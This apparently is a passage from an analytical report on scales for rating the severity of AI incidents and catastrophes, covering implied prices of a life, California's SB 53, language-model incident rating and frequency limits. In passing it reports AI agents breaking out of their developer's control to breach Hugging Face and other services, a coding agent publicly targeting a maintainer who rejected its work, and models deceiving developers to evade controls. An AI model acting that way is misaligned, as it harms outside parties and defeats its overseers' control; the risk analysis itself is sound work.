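| Economy | Temporary disruption to an industry | Major recall and a crisis at a big company | Significant fall in global markets | Vast reduction in global trade | Collapse of global finance | Collapse of the world economy, or AI captures nearly all value |
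| Environment | Local chemical spill | Major oil spill in sensitive waters | Industrial accident with widespread damage | Rapid collapse of an ice sheet | Tipping point into runaway climate change | Global ecosystem collapse |
| Society | Large, disruptive protests | Riots in several cities | Widespread rioting, martial law | Severe destabilisation of several states | Order breaks down in dozens of countries | Widespread collapse of civilisation |
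| Examples | Multi-car crash | Plane crash | 9/11, Hurricane Katrina | Iraq War, Brexit | Second World War | Third World War |

The death tolls come from a formula. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, 144 and so on. Wisakanto and colleagues start from the eighth number, 21, and keep multiplying by the next one. If F(k) is the *k*th Fibonacci number, the upper end of level *n* is:

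D(n) = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

- Level 1 ends at 21 deaths.
- Level 2 ends at 21 × 34 = 714.
- Level 3 ends at 714 × 55 = 39,270.
- Level 4 ends at 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030.
- Level 5 ends at 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320.

Rounding these gives the starting points of Levels 2 to 6 in the table. Level 6 needs no upper limit because the formula would end it at 117 billion deaths, about 14 times the number of people alive.

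The steps between levels get bigger as the scale rises. Level 3 starts at 34 times the death toll of Level 2, and Level 6 starts at 144 times that of Level 5. The multipliers are Fibonacci numbers, each about 1.6 times the one before. Wisakanto and colleagues say the growing steps reflect how harm from AI can cascade through society, from a local incident to a threat to civilisation. They chose where to start in the sequence so that the levels would be practical. There is no evidence that AI disasters follow Fibonacci numbers, and any sequence with growing steps would have worked as well.

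Growing steps let six levels cover everything from one death to the end of humanity, whereas tenfold steps would need ten levels. The disadvantage is that the levels are widest where the most lives are at stake, so a pandemic that kills 4 million people and a war that kills 400 million are both Level 5. The scale still separates large death tolls better than MIT's, because MIT's Level 4 covers parts of three Harm Severity Levels.

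### Putting a price on a death

Both tables put deaths and dollars in the same tiers. This creates an *implied exchange rate*, a money value per death that readers can calculate.

Level 2 of the Harm Severity Levels starts at 20 deaths or $200 million, which implies a value of about $10 million per death. An event that kills 20 people is Level 2 and one that costs $199 million is Level 1, a ranking that makes sense only if each death counts for more than $9.95 million. An event that costs $200 million is also Level 2, while one that kills 19 people is Level 1, so each death must count for less than about $10.5 million.

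Repeating the division at each level gives the following prices.

| Level | Deaths | Damage as printed | Implied price of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million |

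The price of $10 million per death is more or less deliberate, since Wisakanto and colleagues explain that they set the death tolls first and then translated them into equivalent amounts of other harms. It is similar to the values governments have used and somewhat higher than the $6 million Wheatley and colleagues used for nuclear accidents.

The Level 4 damage threshold is almost certainly a misprint for $400 billion, which would restore the price of $10 million and fit the paper's example of Hurricane Katrina. Wisakanto and colleagues list Katrina at Level 3, which matches its 1,800 deaths, but its $125 billion in damage is well above the printed threshold for Level 4. Their Level 4 example with losses equivalent to $500 billion is consistent with either figure.

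The job figures contain a clearer mistake, because Level 5 starts at 15,000 people out of work, which is below the threshold for Level 3. At the first four levels, one death counts the same as about 300 people losing a year's work, so Level 5 should start at about 1 billion people. An assessor who follows the table literally would give the closure of a few large factories the same rating as the Second World War.

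The same ratio implies a dollar value for unemployment. If 300 people out of work for a year are equivalent to one death, and one death is equivalent to $10 million, then a year of unemployment for one person is equivalent to about $33,000. That is plausible as a year's lost pay, but it leaves little for the other effects of losing a job.

The Level 6 figure is harder to explain as a misprint. At $10 million per death, 500 million deaths come to $5,000 trillion, far more than everything in the world is worth. No event could destroy that much property, so the damage row needed a lower figure to be of any use at the top. The lower figure is also defensible on its merits, since a $400 trillion loss would take most of the world's wealth and would itself kill enormous numbers of people, and so may well be as bad as 500 million deaths.

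But the row is for "dollar-equivalent" damage, so an assessor might reasonably include the value of the deaths. At $10 million each, 40 million deaths would come to $400 trillion, which is Level 6, although 40 million deaths are Level 5 in the row above. Wisakanto and colleagues put the Second World War, which killed more than 60 million people, at Level 5, but by this calculation it would be Level 6.

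### What counts as a catastrophe

MIT's scale implies different dollar values for a death at Levels 4 and 5. Level 4 starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which implies $1 million a death. Level 5 starts at just over 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies just under $100,000 a death. Starting Level 5 at $10 billion would close the gap between the two levels' dollar bands, but it would widen this mismatch by lowering the Level 5 value to about $10,000 a death.

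The defence of the low price per death at Level 6 of the other scale doesn't work here, because the world can withstand a loss of $100 billion. Insurers now expect to pay more than that for natural catastrophes in an average year. The threshold for a catastrophic financial loss would have to be $1 trillion to match the price per death at Level 4, or $10 trillion to value each death at $10 million.

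The top level's damage threshold is low relative to its death threshold, so expensive events can reach it even if they kill relatively few people. If an AI failure did as much harm as Katrina, its 1,800 deaths would be Level 4, but its $125 billion in damage would be Level 5. Because the highest level counts, the failure would be a catastrophe, in the same tier as human extinction. Katrina is in the lower half of the Harm Severity Levels.

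This affects how to read the expert survey, in which experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A newspaper reader will probably picture a million deaths, while some of the experts may have been thinking of a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one type of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easy to quantify, and that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across the 10 percent line.

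California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets a much lower threshold. It requires large AI developers to plan for "catastrophic risks", meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour by the AI, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control.

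SB 53's thresholds of $1 billion in damage and 50 people killed or seriously injured imply a value of $20 million per person. That is twice the value in the Harm Severity Levels, even though SB 53 counts a serious injury as equal to a death. The legislature probably did not intend to value anyone's life. It needed to separate major disasters from ordinary accidents, and it used two round numbers to do so. But a developer deciding which risks to plan for would still have to treat the two thresholds as equivalent.

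Placing the California threshold on the other two scales shows how differently they treat money.

| Threshold in SB 53 | Level on MIT's scale | Harm Severity Level |
|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths | 3 of 5, Substantial | 2 of 6, Tragic |
| Just over $1 billion | 4 of 5, Severe | 2 of 6, Tragic |

In California, a catastrophe starts at 51 people killed or seriously injured, while it starts at about 1 million deaths on MIT's scale and 500 million on the Harm Severity Levels. The largest threshold is about 10 million times the smallest, so it helps to check which threshold each estimate uses before comparing two estimates of the chance of an "AI catastrophe".

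### Harms in the same tier may not be equal

Wisakanto and colleagues intended the harms in each tier to be equivalent, but Mylius wrote that he did not assert equivalence between levels across categories, and that each level was only a relative measure within its own type of harm. Read that way, his scale puts no price on a life, because a Level 4 death toll need not be as severe as a Level 4 financial loss.

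A scale with several kinds of anchor implies a price for life as soon as anyone combines its lists to give an event a single rating, whether or not its designers chose that price. Under the rule that the highest level counts, a $100 billion loss ranks above 900,000 deaths. Counting how many events reached Level 4, whatever the type of harm, also implies a price.

Saeri and colleagues used the rule but were aware of the problem. They warn that the anchors at a given level might not be equivalent, and they suggest that authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. If so, a $100 billion loss is in the same tier as something as bad as 100 million deaths, which values each death at $1,000. They used the scale anyway because it was the best way they could find to compare very different harms.

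The problem remains when harms are intangible, but it is harder to see. Although the table gives no dollar figure for lock-in that readers could use to calculate a ratio, a rater who puts lock-in in the same tier as 1 million deaths has still judged how many lives democracy is worth. The same is true of scales that use no numbers. The Australian government's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes damage to the accessibility of public services in words, starting with brief inconvenience at the lowest level. Anyone who treats a "major" loss of access as equal to a "major" harm of another kind is making a trade-off, and critics have no figure to check.

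Neither scale has a separate row for loss of human control over AI, but Wisakanto and colleagues give an AI system that permanently disempowers humanity as an example of Level 6, the highest level on their scale. This is the same level as 500 million deaths. People who think that humanity's future matters more than its present population would rate permanent disempowerment as far more severe than that.

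An analyst can reasonably deal with this in two ways. One is to follow Mylius and keep the types of harm separate, with one exceedance curve for deaths, another for financial loss and another for damage to democracy. This avoids having to price any harm, but an event that causes several types will appear on several curves, and the curves cannot be added together. The other is to choose an exchange rate openly, as Wisakanto and colleagues came close to doing, and calculate all the anchors from it. Readers who disagree with $10 million can then use their own figure and see which events change tier.

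## Rating AI incidents and near misses

Governments rate their own nuclear accidents and the National Hurricane Center rates hurricanes, but no official body rates AI incidents. Researchers rate them instead, increasingly with the help of language models, relying on whatever reports other people choose to submit.

### From a submitted report to a severity level

The AI Incident Database, the public collection that MIT's tracker uses, takes reports from the public and from experts. The database's *CSETv0* describes an earlier scheme in which two CSET annotators independently classified each incident and other people reviewed their work.

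Mylius expected the number of incidents to outgrow what human annotators could handle, so he gave the job to Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. His tool sends the model two requests per incident:

1. Summarise the reports, and list the harms they describe by type.
2. Rate the severity of each harm, using only the list from the first step.

The second request leaves out the original reports because their commentary had contributed to wrong ratings. This is a sensible precaution, though it also means that the second step cannot recover a harm that the first one missed. The tool records a short reason for each decision and a confidence score that depends on how much information the reports contained. A company called Arcola AI runs the process, which has covered 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*

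The available reports limit how accurately anyone can rate an AI incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about cause, extent of harm and severity is unavoidable. MIT's *incident timeline* adds that reporting is voluntary, so the sample is biased to some degree.

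### Checking the model against people

Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of the 1,600 incidents, or about 320, had severity ratings one or two levels away from what a human would give. A few were much further off. He advised treating trends in the data as illustrative.

Even a much lower error rate could distort the top tiers, because they contain so few incidents. Suppose that 10 of the 1,600 incidents belong in Level 4 or above, and that the tool rates all 10 correctly. If it puts 1 percent of the other 1,590 there by mistake, it adds about 16 incidents, so most of those in the top tiers don't belong there. People could correct this by rereading everything rated 4 or 5, but they would have to reread the rest to find serious incidents that the tool had rated too low.

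MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal check, which compared eight language models with ratings that human raters had agreed on. The simpler of its two measures was the share of incidents on which both chose the same category. That can be flattering: if 80 percent of incidents were Level 2, a tool that always answered "2" would be right 80 percent of the time. The other measure, *quadratic weighted kappa*, corrects for this:

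κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here *Oᵢⱼ* is the share of incidents that one rater puts at level *i* and the other at level *j*. *Eᵢⱼ* is the share expected there if each rater assigned levels at random but used each level as often as they actually did. Perfect agreement scores 1, and the tool that always assigns Level 2 scores 0. Confusing Level 1 with Level 4 counts nine times as much as confusing Level 2 with Level 3.

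MIT reports that its tool agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. How encouraging this is depends on how well the experts agree. Kappa, the agreement statistic, also treats all steps between levels as equal, which an ordinal scale doesn't justify. Confusing Levels 1 and 2 for physical harm, which means mistaking minor injuries for serious ones, counts as much as confusing Levels 4 and 5, which can mean mistaking hundreds of deaths for millions. A tool could therefore score well and still be unreliable at the levels that matter most for a catastrophe model.

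### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, treat severity as one step in a longer procedure. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and a rater works through them in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as some do for military uses?
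3. Did AI help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the rater assesses them together.
5. What type of harm did it do, and did the severity reach Level 4 or 5?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
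7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The procedure ends in "escalate", "alert" or "discard". An incident that meets the third criterion is escalated immediately, even if nobody has been harmed. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Other incidents normally have to reach Level 4 and spread across borders to be escalated. A near miss leads to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help.

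They then applied the criteria to ten incidents.

| Incident | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | A group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Sexual deepfakes | Thousands of people used the Grok image generator to make sexualised images of others without consent, including minors | Escalate |
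| Exposed database | Researchers got into the database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| Psychological harm | Large numbers of chatbot users showed signs of mental illness, with reports of hospitalisations and deaths | Escalate |
| Attack on a programmer | A coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
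| Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities stopped an alleged terror plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Military targeting | Israel's armed forces reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| Missed warning | OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Influence campaigns | Russian military intelligence funded campaigns that used AI to mass-produce fake news | Escalate |
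| Poisoned training data | A pro-Kremlin network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation for chatbots to learn | Escalate |

The discarded incidents include a war and a school shooting, so the discard outcomes are not tiers of severity. The rater discarded the shooting because AI was only a possible way of detecting the danger, and the war because military cases are out of scope.

Gomez and colleagues found that the criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. But they both wrote the criteria and judged the results, so the exercise is better at exposing unclear rules than at measuring accuracy. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently. The attack on the programmer could be one of those cases. They class it as a loss-of-control incident, and loss of developer control should trigger immediate escalation, yet they gave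 it only an alert. They may have been cautious because nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

### Why mass harm stopped at Level 3

At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, which would add up to a million in about six days. In the psychological case, OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

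Neither incident reached Level 4 for any single type of harm. Both were at Level 3 for several types at once, but the scale has no rule for combining ratings. Gomez and colleagues add that the main harms, such as distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity, don't match any of the existing anchors. The wording of MIT's anchors can also make incidents hard to rate, because Level 4 for malicious content starts with large coordinated attacks, while the people making deepfakes acted separately. The tracker's newer category for psychological harm lets raters record distress, but they still have no rule for combining ratings across categories.

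The rater nevertheless used the criteria to escalate both incidents. Gomez and colleagues explain that the rater grouped the individual cases under the fourth criterion, and the total harm was then severe enough to pass the fifth. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that neither incident reached Level 4 on the written anchors. They seem to have relied on their own judgement that the total harm was severe, supported by how regulators had responded. Many people would agree with them, but a rater who followed the anchors literally would have stopped at Level 3.

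The Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale's rule for combining scores could help. It raises a storm's category by one if two of its hazards tie at 3 or above, and the same rule would make both incidents Level 4. However, MIT's types of harm overlap, unlike wind and rain. A single deepfake can violate the victim's privacy and civil rights and also count as malicious content, so the rule could raise an incident's level by counting the same injury several times.

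Gomez and colleagues also suggest adjusting severity ratings when victims are vulnerable. Existing scales rate a deepfake of a child the same as one of an adult, although the law treats them differently.

### Harm without an event

The psychological case has no start or end date. Gomez and colleagues call it a *standing condition*, a mild, continuing harm across a large population with no single incident to isolate. Their other examples are cumulative manipulation and the gradual decline of reliable information.

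Establishing whether chatbots caused these symptoms is difficult. OpenAI's 500,000 users come from a population of roughly 700 million, many of whom would have had the symptoms without ever using a chatbot. Nobody can tell from one conversation whether the harm would have happened anyway.

The criteria also fail at a more basic level for worldwide, continuous harms, which always meet the tests for spreading across borders. Raters must either keep such a harm escalated permanently or never escalate it.

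Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, regulators would agree on categories of harm, require continuous monitoring and then set tolerances, so that an unusual rise would trigger a response. Regulators haven't yet agreed on the categories. OpenAI reports risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic reports "disempowerment potential", which was severe in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The two categories overlap but aren't the same, so nobody can add or compare the figures. Anthropic also found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, which is the kind of change this method could detect. But the method would never trigger a response to a harm that was already widespread when monitoring began and then stayed level.

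Standing conditions don't fit an exceedance curve either, because drawing one requires a count of events per year. The distress among ChatGPT users could be counted as one severe event that never ends, 52 weekly events, or half a million small ones, and each choice gives a different curve for the same harm. The number of people harmed per year would be more informative, but it measures the amount of harm rather than the frequency of events.

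### The Hugging Face breach on three scales

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later said that the agents had also breached other services (Moon, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*, 29 July 2026). It published its official account of the failures behind the Hugging Face breach on 26 August (Washenko, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A severity rating made in mid-July would therefore have been based on a smaller known breach than one made six weeks later.

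The breach reportedly involved intrusion into computer systems, not death or injury, so its rating for realised harm depends mainly on the cost and any personal data exposed. Level 2 or 3 on MIT's scale is a reasonable provisional rating, because Level 4 would require at least $100 million in losses or exposure of identifiable data on more than a million people. The Harm Severity Levels start at one death or $10 million in damage, so the breach might not reach the lowest level.

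The eight criteria give almost the opposite result. Agents that attack outside companies against their developer's wishes appear to meet the test for loss of control, which would mean immediate escalation regardless of the damage. California's SB 53 is closer to the harm scales. Gomez and colleagues found that only one of its triggers applies without confirmed harm, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

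An INES-style rating for failed safeguards would depend on the worst possible outcome and on which safeguards still worked. OpenAI's controls failed to contain the agents, and the defences of the services they attacked failed to keep them out. If the agents could have caused a major disaster, the breach could get a 3, the highest rating for a near miss. Otherwise, its maximum rating would be lower.

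The breach could therefore be a 3 on both MIT's scale and an INES-style one, but the match would be a coincidence. MIT's Level 3 covers events with up to 99 deaths, while an INES-style Level 3 for failed safeguards can apply even if nobody was hurt.

### Hinton's Three Mile Island

In a *Guardian* interview in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared that summer's breaches to the Three Mile Island accident. The Italian newspaper Libero Quotidiano reported the comparison, and the Hungarian site 444 described it as a warning sign in *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). Hinton made the same comparison about Hugging Face on Channel 4 News, according to *Все още сме нямали AI-Чернобил* on the Bulgarian site Dir.bg.

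Three Mile Island is a good comparison for the harm done by the OpenAI breach, since the accident did almost no harm outside the plant, but it is a weaker comparison for how the safeguards performed. Three Mile Island was rated Level 5 because its fuel melted, but the plant's containment held, whereas OpenAI's agents got out and reached other organisations. The breach was therefore closer to a small nuclear release than to a contained meltdown.

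Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* that Hinton expects an AI "Chernobyl" in 2026 or 2027. He probably wasn't thinking about INES levels. Three Mile Island came seven years before Chernobyl, but we can infer very little from one pair of nuclear accidents about how soon a disaster will follow a warning in AI.

By "Chernobyl" Hinton means an AI-powered attack that causes a huge power failure or brings down the financial system, and he thinks the world could recover from it. The world economy produces roughly $2 trillion a week, so a week-long financial failure that destroyed a twentieth of that output would cost about $100 billion, enough for Level 5, the top tier of MIT's scale. In *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), Hinton also says there is a "significant chance"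 that AI could exterminate humanity. Extinction would get the same rating, so the scale would not distinguish it from a disaster that humanity could recover from.

### What an AI version of INES would need

An AI scale with all three INES criteria would need anchors for each one and evidence that raters could check.

| INES criterion | What an AI version would need | Evidence available now |
|---|---|---|
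| Harm to people and the environment | Tiers for each type of harm, and a way to establish AI's role | Incident reports, plus occasional disclosures by developers |
| Damage to barriers and controls | A list of barriers, and a measure of how badly each one failed | Developers' internal records and the reports they choose to publish |
| Loss of defence in depth | An agreed worst case for each system, and a count of independent safeguards still working | A few investigated near misses |

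There is some evidence on harm, though it is biased and incomplete. Barriers are harder to assess. A nuclear rater can measure radiation in a working area, but the third of the eight criteria covers only whether a developer lost control, not how much. The test for irreversible damage from Gomez and colleagues may be a starting point. Raters using it consider in turn whether people can contain the problem, regain control, repair the technical systems and undo the effects on society. An AI scale could rate a failure by how many of those steps were still possible.

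European financial rules require banks to assess computer failures against numerical thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses. An AI developer could report similar figures, such as how many outside systems an agent reached and how long it ran before anyone stopped it.

Defence in depth is the hardest of the three to rate, because it depends on a worst case that experts don't agree on. The Moltbook incident shows how much the worst case can affect a rating. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at Level 2 or 3, because about 35,000 email addresses were exposed, but thought it could have reached Level 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the 1.5 million access tokens in the same database.

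Raters also need to hear about near misses. Aviation authorities investigate them under a no-blame principle, but Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires developers to report them. For most types of incident, developers are almost the only people who can see the danger before it does harm, and they have the least reason to disclose it. Publishing a high rating for every disclosed near miss could make developers even less willing to report them.

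Even with good evidence, combining the three scores into one number could distort a catastrophe model's count of harmful events. Suppose that in one year an AI failure kills 20 people and nine other systems briefly escape their developers' control without hurting anyone. If all ten events are rated Level 3, an analyst who reads the levels as measures of harm would count ten events as harmful as the fatal one. Leaving out the near misses would correct the count but hide nine warnings from the public.

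The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) uses separate terms for actual and potential harm. Actual harm can be an incident, a serious incident or a disaster, while potential harm is a hazard or a serious hazard. An AI version of INES could also keep the two separate by publishing all three scores instead of only the highest. A modeller could then use near misses as evidence of how often accidents happen, as Wheatley and Kröger's team proposed for nuclear power, but would still need to know how many near misses occur for each disaster.

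## Using the frequency of each tier in place of monetary loss

An analyst who has a scale that measures only harm can build an exceedance curve over its tiers in four steps:

1. List the types of event that could do serious harm, and define them so that no event belongs to two types.
2. Estimate how many times a year each type happens.
3. Estimate the probability that an event of each type reaches each tier.
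4. For each tier, multiply each type's yearly rate by its probability of reaching that tier or a higher one, then add up the results.

If *λᵢ* is the yearly rate of type *i*, and *pᵢ(k)* is the probability that such an event reaches tier *k* or above, the exceedance frequency is:

F(k) = Σ λᵢ pᵢ(k)

An insurer does the same sum with the event loss table, but checks whether each event's loss exceeds a given amount of money.

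### An invented example

Suppose a five-tier scale covers two types of event. Type A is the failure of a widely used AI system, and type B is an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure. All the numbers are invented.

| Type | Events a year | Chance of tier 4 or above | Chance of tier 5 | Events a year at tier 4 or above | Events a year at tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 20% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
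| B | 0.05 | 40% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.55 | – | – | 0.12 | 0.02 |

An event at tier 4 or above happens about once every 8 years, and a tier 5 event about once every 50. The chance of at least one tier 5 event in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.02 × 10), or 18 percent.

A regulator can also use the table to choose between safeguards. Halving the rate of type A lowers the tier 4 total to 0.07 and the tier 5 total to 0.015, while halving the rate of type B lowers them to 0.11 and 0.015. Both safeguards prevent the same number of tier 5 events, but the first prevents more tier 4 events. If they cost the same, the first is better, however much worse tier 5 is than tier 4.

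The rate of type B is the hardest number to estimate, because such attacks are rare. A tier 5 event would happen about once in 9 years if the rate were ten times higher, and about once in 91 years if it were ten times lower. A model of dollar losses would have the same difficulty.

The yearly frequencies can be added together even if one event makes another more likely, but the 18 percent chance of at least one tier 5 event in ten years depends on events arriving independently. If tier 5 events always came in pairs, the average would still be 0.02 a year, but the chance of seeing any in ten years would fall to about 10 percent.

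### Limits on how often disasters may happen

Regulators in several industries already limit the frequency of severe events without estimating their monetary cost. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* discusses the long history of such thresholds, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives an example from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The paper converts this to one in 114,155 plane-years, which assumes that planes fly around the clock. At 3,000 flight hours a year, the limit is about one in 333,000 plane-years.

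The limit applies to each kind of failure separately. Aviation officials allowed a total of one catastrophic failure per 10 million flight hours, then divided it among the 100 or so kinds of potentially catastrophic failure they assumed a plane has. F(k) uses the same sum in the other direction, adding up the types to get a total.

Nuclear regulators use two tiers. In a *core damage* accident, the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt. In a *large release*, a lot of radioactive material also escapes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for core damage is one accident in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Its benchmark for large releases that happen too early for people nearby to evacuate is one in 100,000 years.

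Engineers can estimate such low frequencies because they know how often the parts of a reactor fail. They list the faults that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that every backup fails. Operators have tested pumps, valves and generators many thousands of times, and reactor designs change slowly, so old data stay relevant.

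The estimates can still be too optimistic. Five power reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, although many of the world's reactors never had to meet the US benchmark.

Safety regulators for chemical plants and other hazardous sites use an *F–N curve*, which plots the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least *N* people. It is an exceedance curve with deaths in place of dollars. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe the probability of an event with many deaths as *societal risk*, and the yearly chance that one particular person dies as *individual risk*. A plant with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 1,000 of its neighbours at once poses the same individual risk as a hazard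 that kills each of them separately with that probability, but a higher societal risk.

A regulator can draw a line on the F–N chart and treat anything above it as intolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set one point on its line at 50 deaths once in 5,000 years for a single site. The Dutch guideline allows an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more deaths once in 10 million years. An accident with ten times as many deaths must therefore be a hundred times as rare. That ratio is a value judgement about large disasters, but officials could make it without pricing a life. The method works because investigators can count deaths, planners know roughly how many people live near a site, and the regulator can refuse a permit.

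The same kind of limit would work for tiers. If a regulator allowed 0.1 events a year at tier 4 or above and 0.001 at tier 5, the invented example would exceed the first limit by 20 percent and reach 20 times the second. The regulator would not have to decide how many tier 4 events are as bad as one tier 5 event.

An AI regulator would also have to decide whether a limit applies to one model, one developer or the whole industry. The difference is large for nuclear power. If each of the 388 reactors in the 2015 accident study just met the US benchmark for core damage, the world would still have such an accident about every 26 years on average.

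AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which trigger extra safeguards when a model gains a dangerous capability. Ziosi and colleagues point out that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and capability thresholds include neither. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* reported in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a limit that combined probability and severity.

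Frequency limits would not necessarily make AI companies more honest. Khlaaf and West warn that without a risk tolerance that society accepts, these companies can use the language of safety engineering for thresholds that nobody can verify. A company could do the same with tier frequencies it estimated itself.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues is the closest thing to real data for a tier curve. It is a *Delphi* study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

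For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five tiers of MIT's scale, according to how likely each level of harm was by September 2030. They did this once assuming no new AI-specific safeguards, and again assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. Adding up the points from the top tier downwards turns each answer into an exceedance curve.

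The table gives the top-tier results for the five risks the experts expected to be most severe. The top tier starts at just over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The yearly rates are our conversions.

| Risk | Chance by 2030, no new safeguards (95% interval) | Yearly rate | Chance with safeguards | Yearly rate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 0.048 | 12% | 0.026 |
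| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 0.047 | 12% | 0.026 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 0.040 | 11% | 0.023 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 0.036 | 7% | 0.015 |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 0.027 | 5–10% | 0.010–0.021 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether through misuse, accident or an AI system with the wrong goals. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, but they do not account for the possibility that AI experts as a group are wrong.

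To convert 21.5 percent over five years into a yearly rate, we calculate −ln(1 − 0.215) / 5, which is 0.048, or about one catastrophe every 21 years. This assumes that the rate stays constant, which is doubtful when the technology is changing so quickly. If the rate doubled every year instead, the same 21.5 percent would mean a rate of about 0.008 in the first year and 0.125 in the fifth, so an insurer selling a one-year policy would need to know how the rate changes over time.

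A constant rate also implies that the event can happen again. That is reasonable for a large cyberattack but not for human extinction or a permanent dictatorship, which are in the same tier.

It is also unclear whether the experts were rating single events. The question was about the severity of harm over five years, which could mean the worst event or the total. When Saeri and colleagues tested the survey, they raised the financial threshold for the top tier from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage a year, added up over many incidents. If the experts were rating the total, fraud that cost $20 billion a year would reach the top tier within five years without any single disaster, and converting the probability of reaching that tier into a number of events would make little sense.

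The comparison between the two scenarios is easier for a policymaker to use because it doesn't require putting a price on a catastrophe. For dangerous capabilities, the safeguards lower the yearly rate by nearly half. But the survey deliberately described the safeguards only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

### Why the 24 probabilities cannot be added

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and the other six had more than 5 percent. These minimum figures add up to 210 percent, so their sum cannot be the probability of at least one catastrophe. If the risks were independent, that probability would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or 89 percent. If instead every catastrophe also counted under dangerous capabilities, it would equal that risk's 21.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they warn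 that the outcomes are probably correlated.

Adding the yearly rates would not solve the problem, because the 24 risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers, could lead to either. One pandemic could therefore add to three of the 24 rates. A survey meant to produce a single curve would have to ask about separate types of event, as in the first of the four steps.

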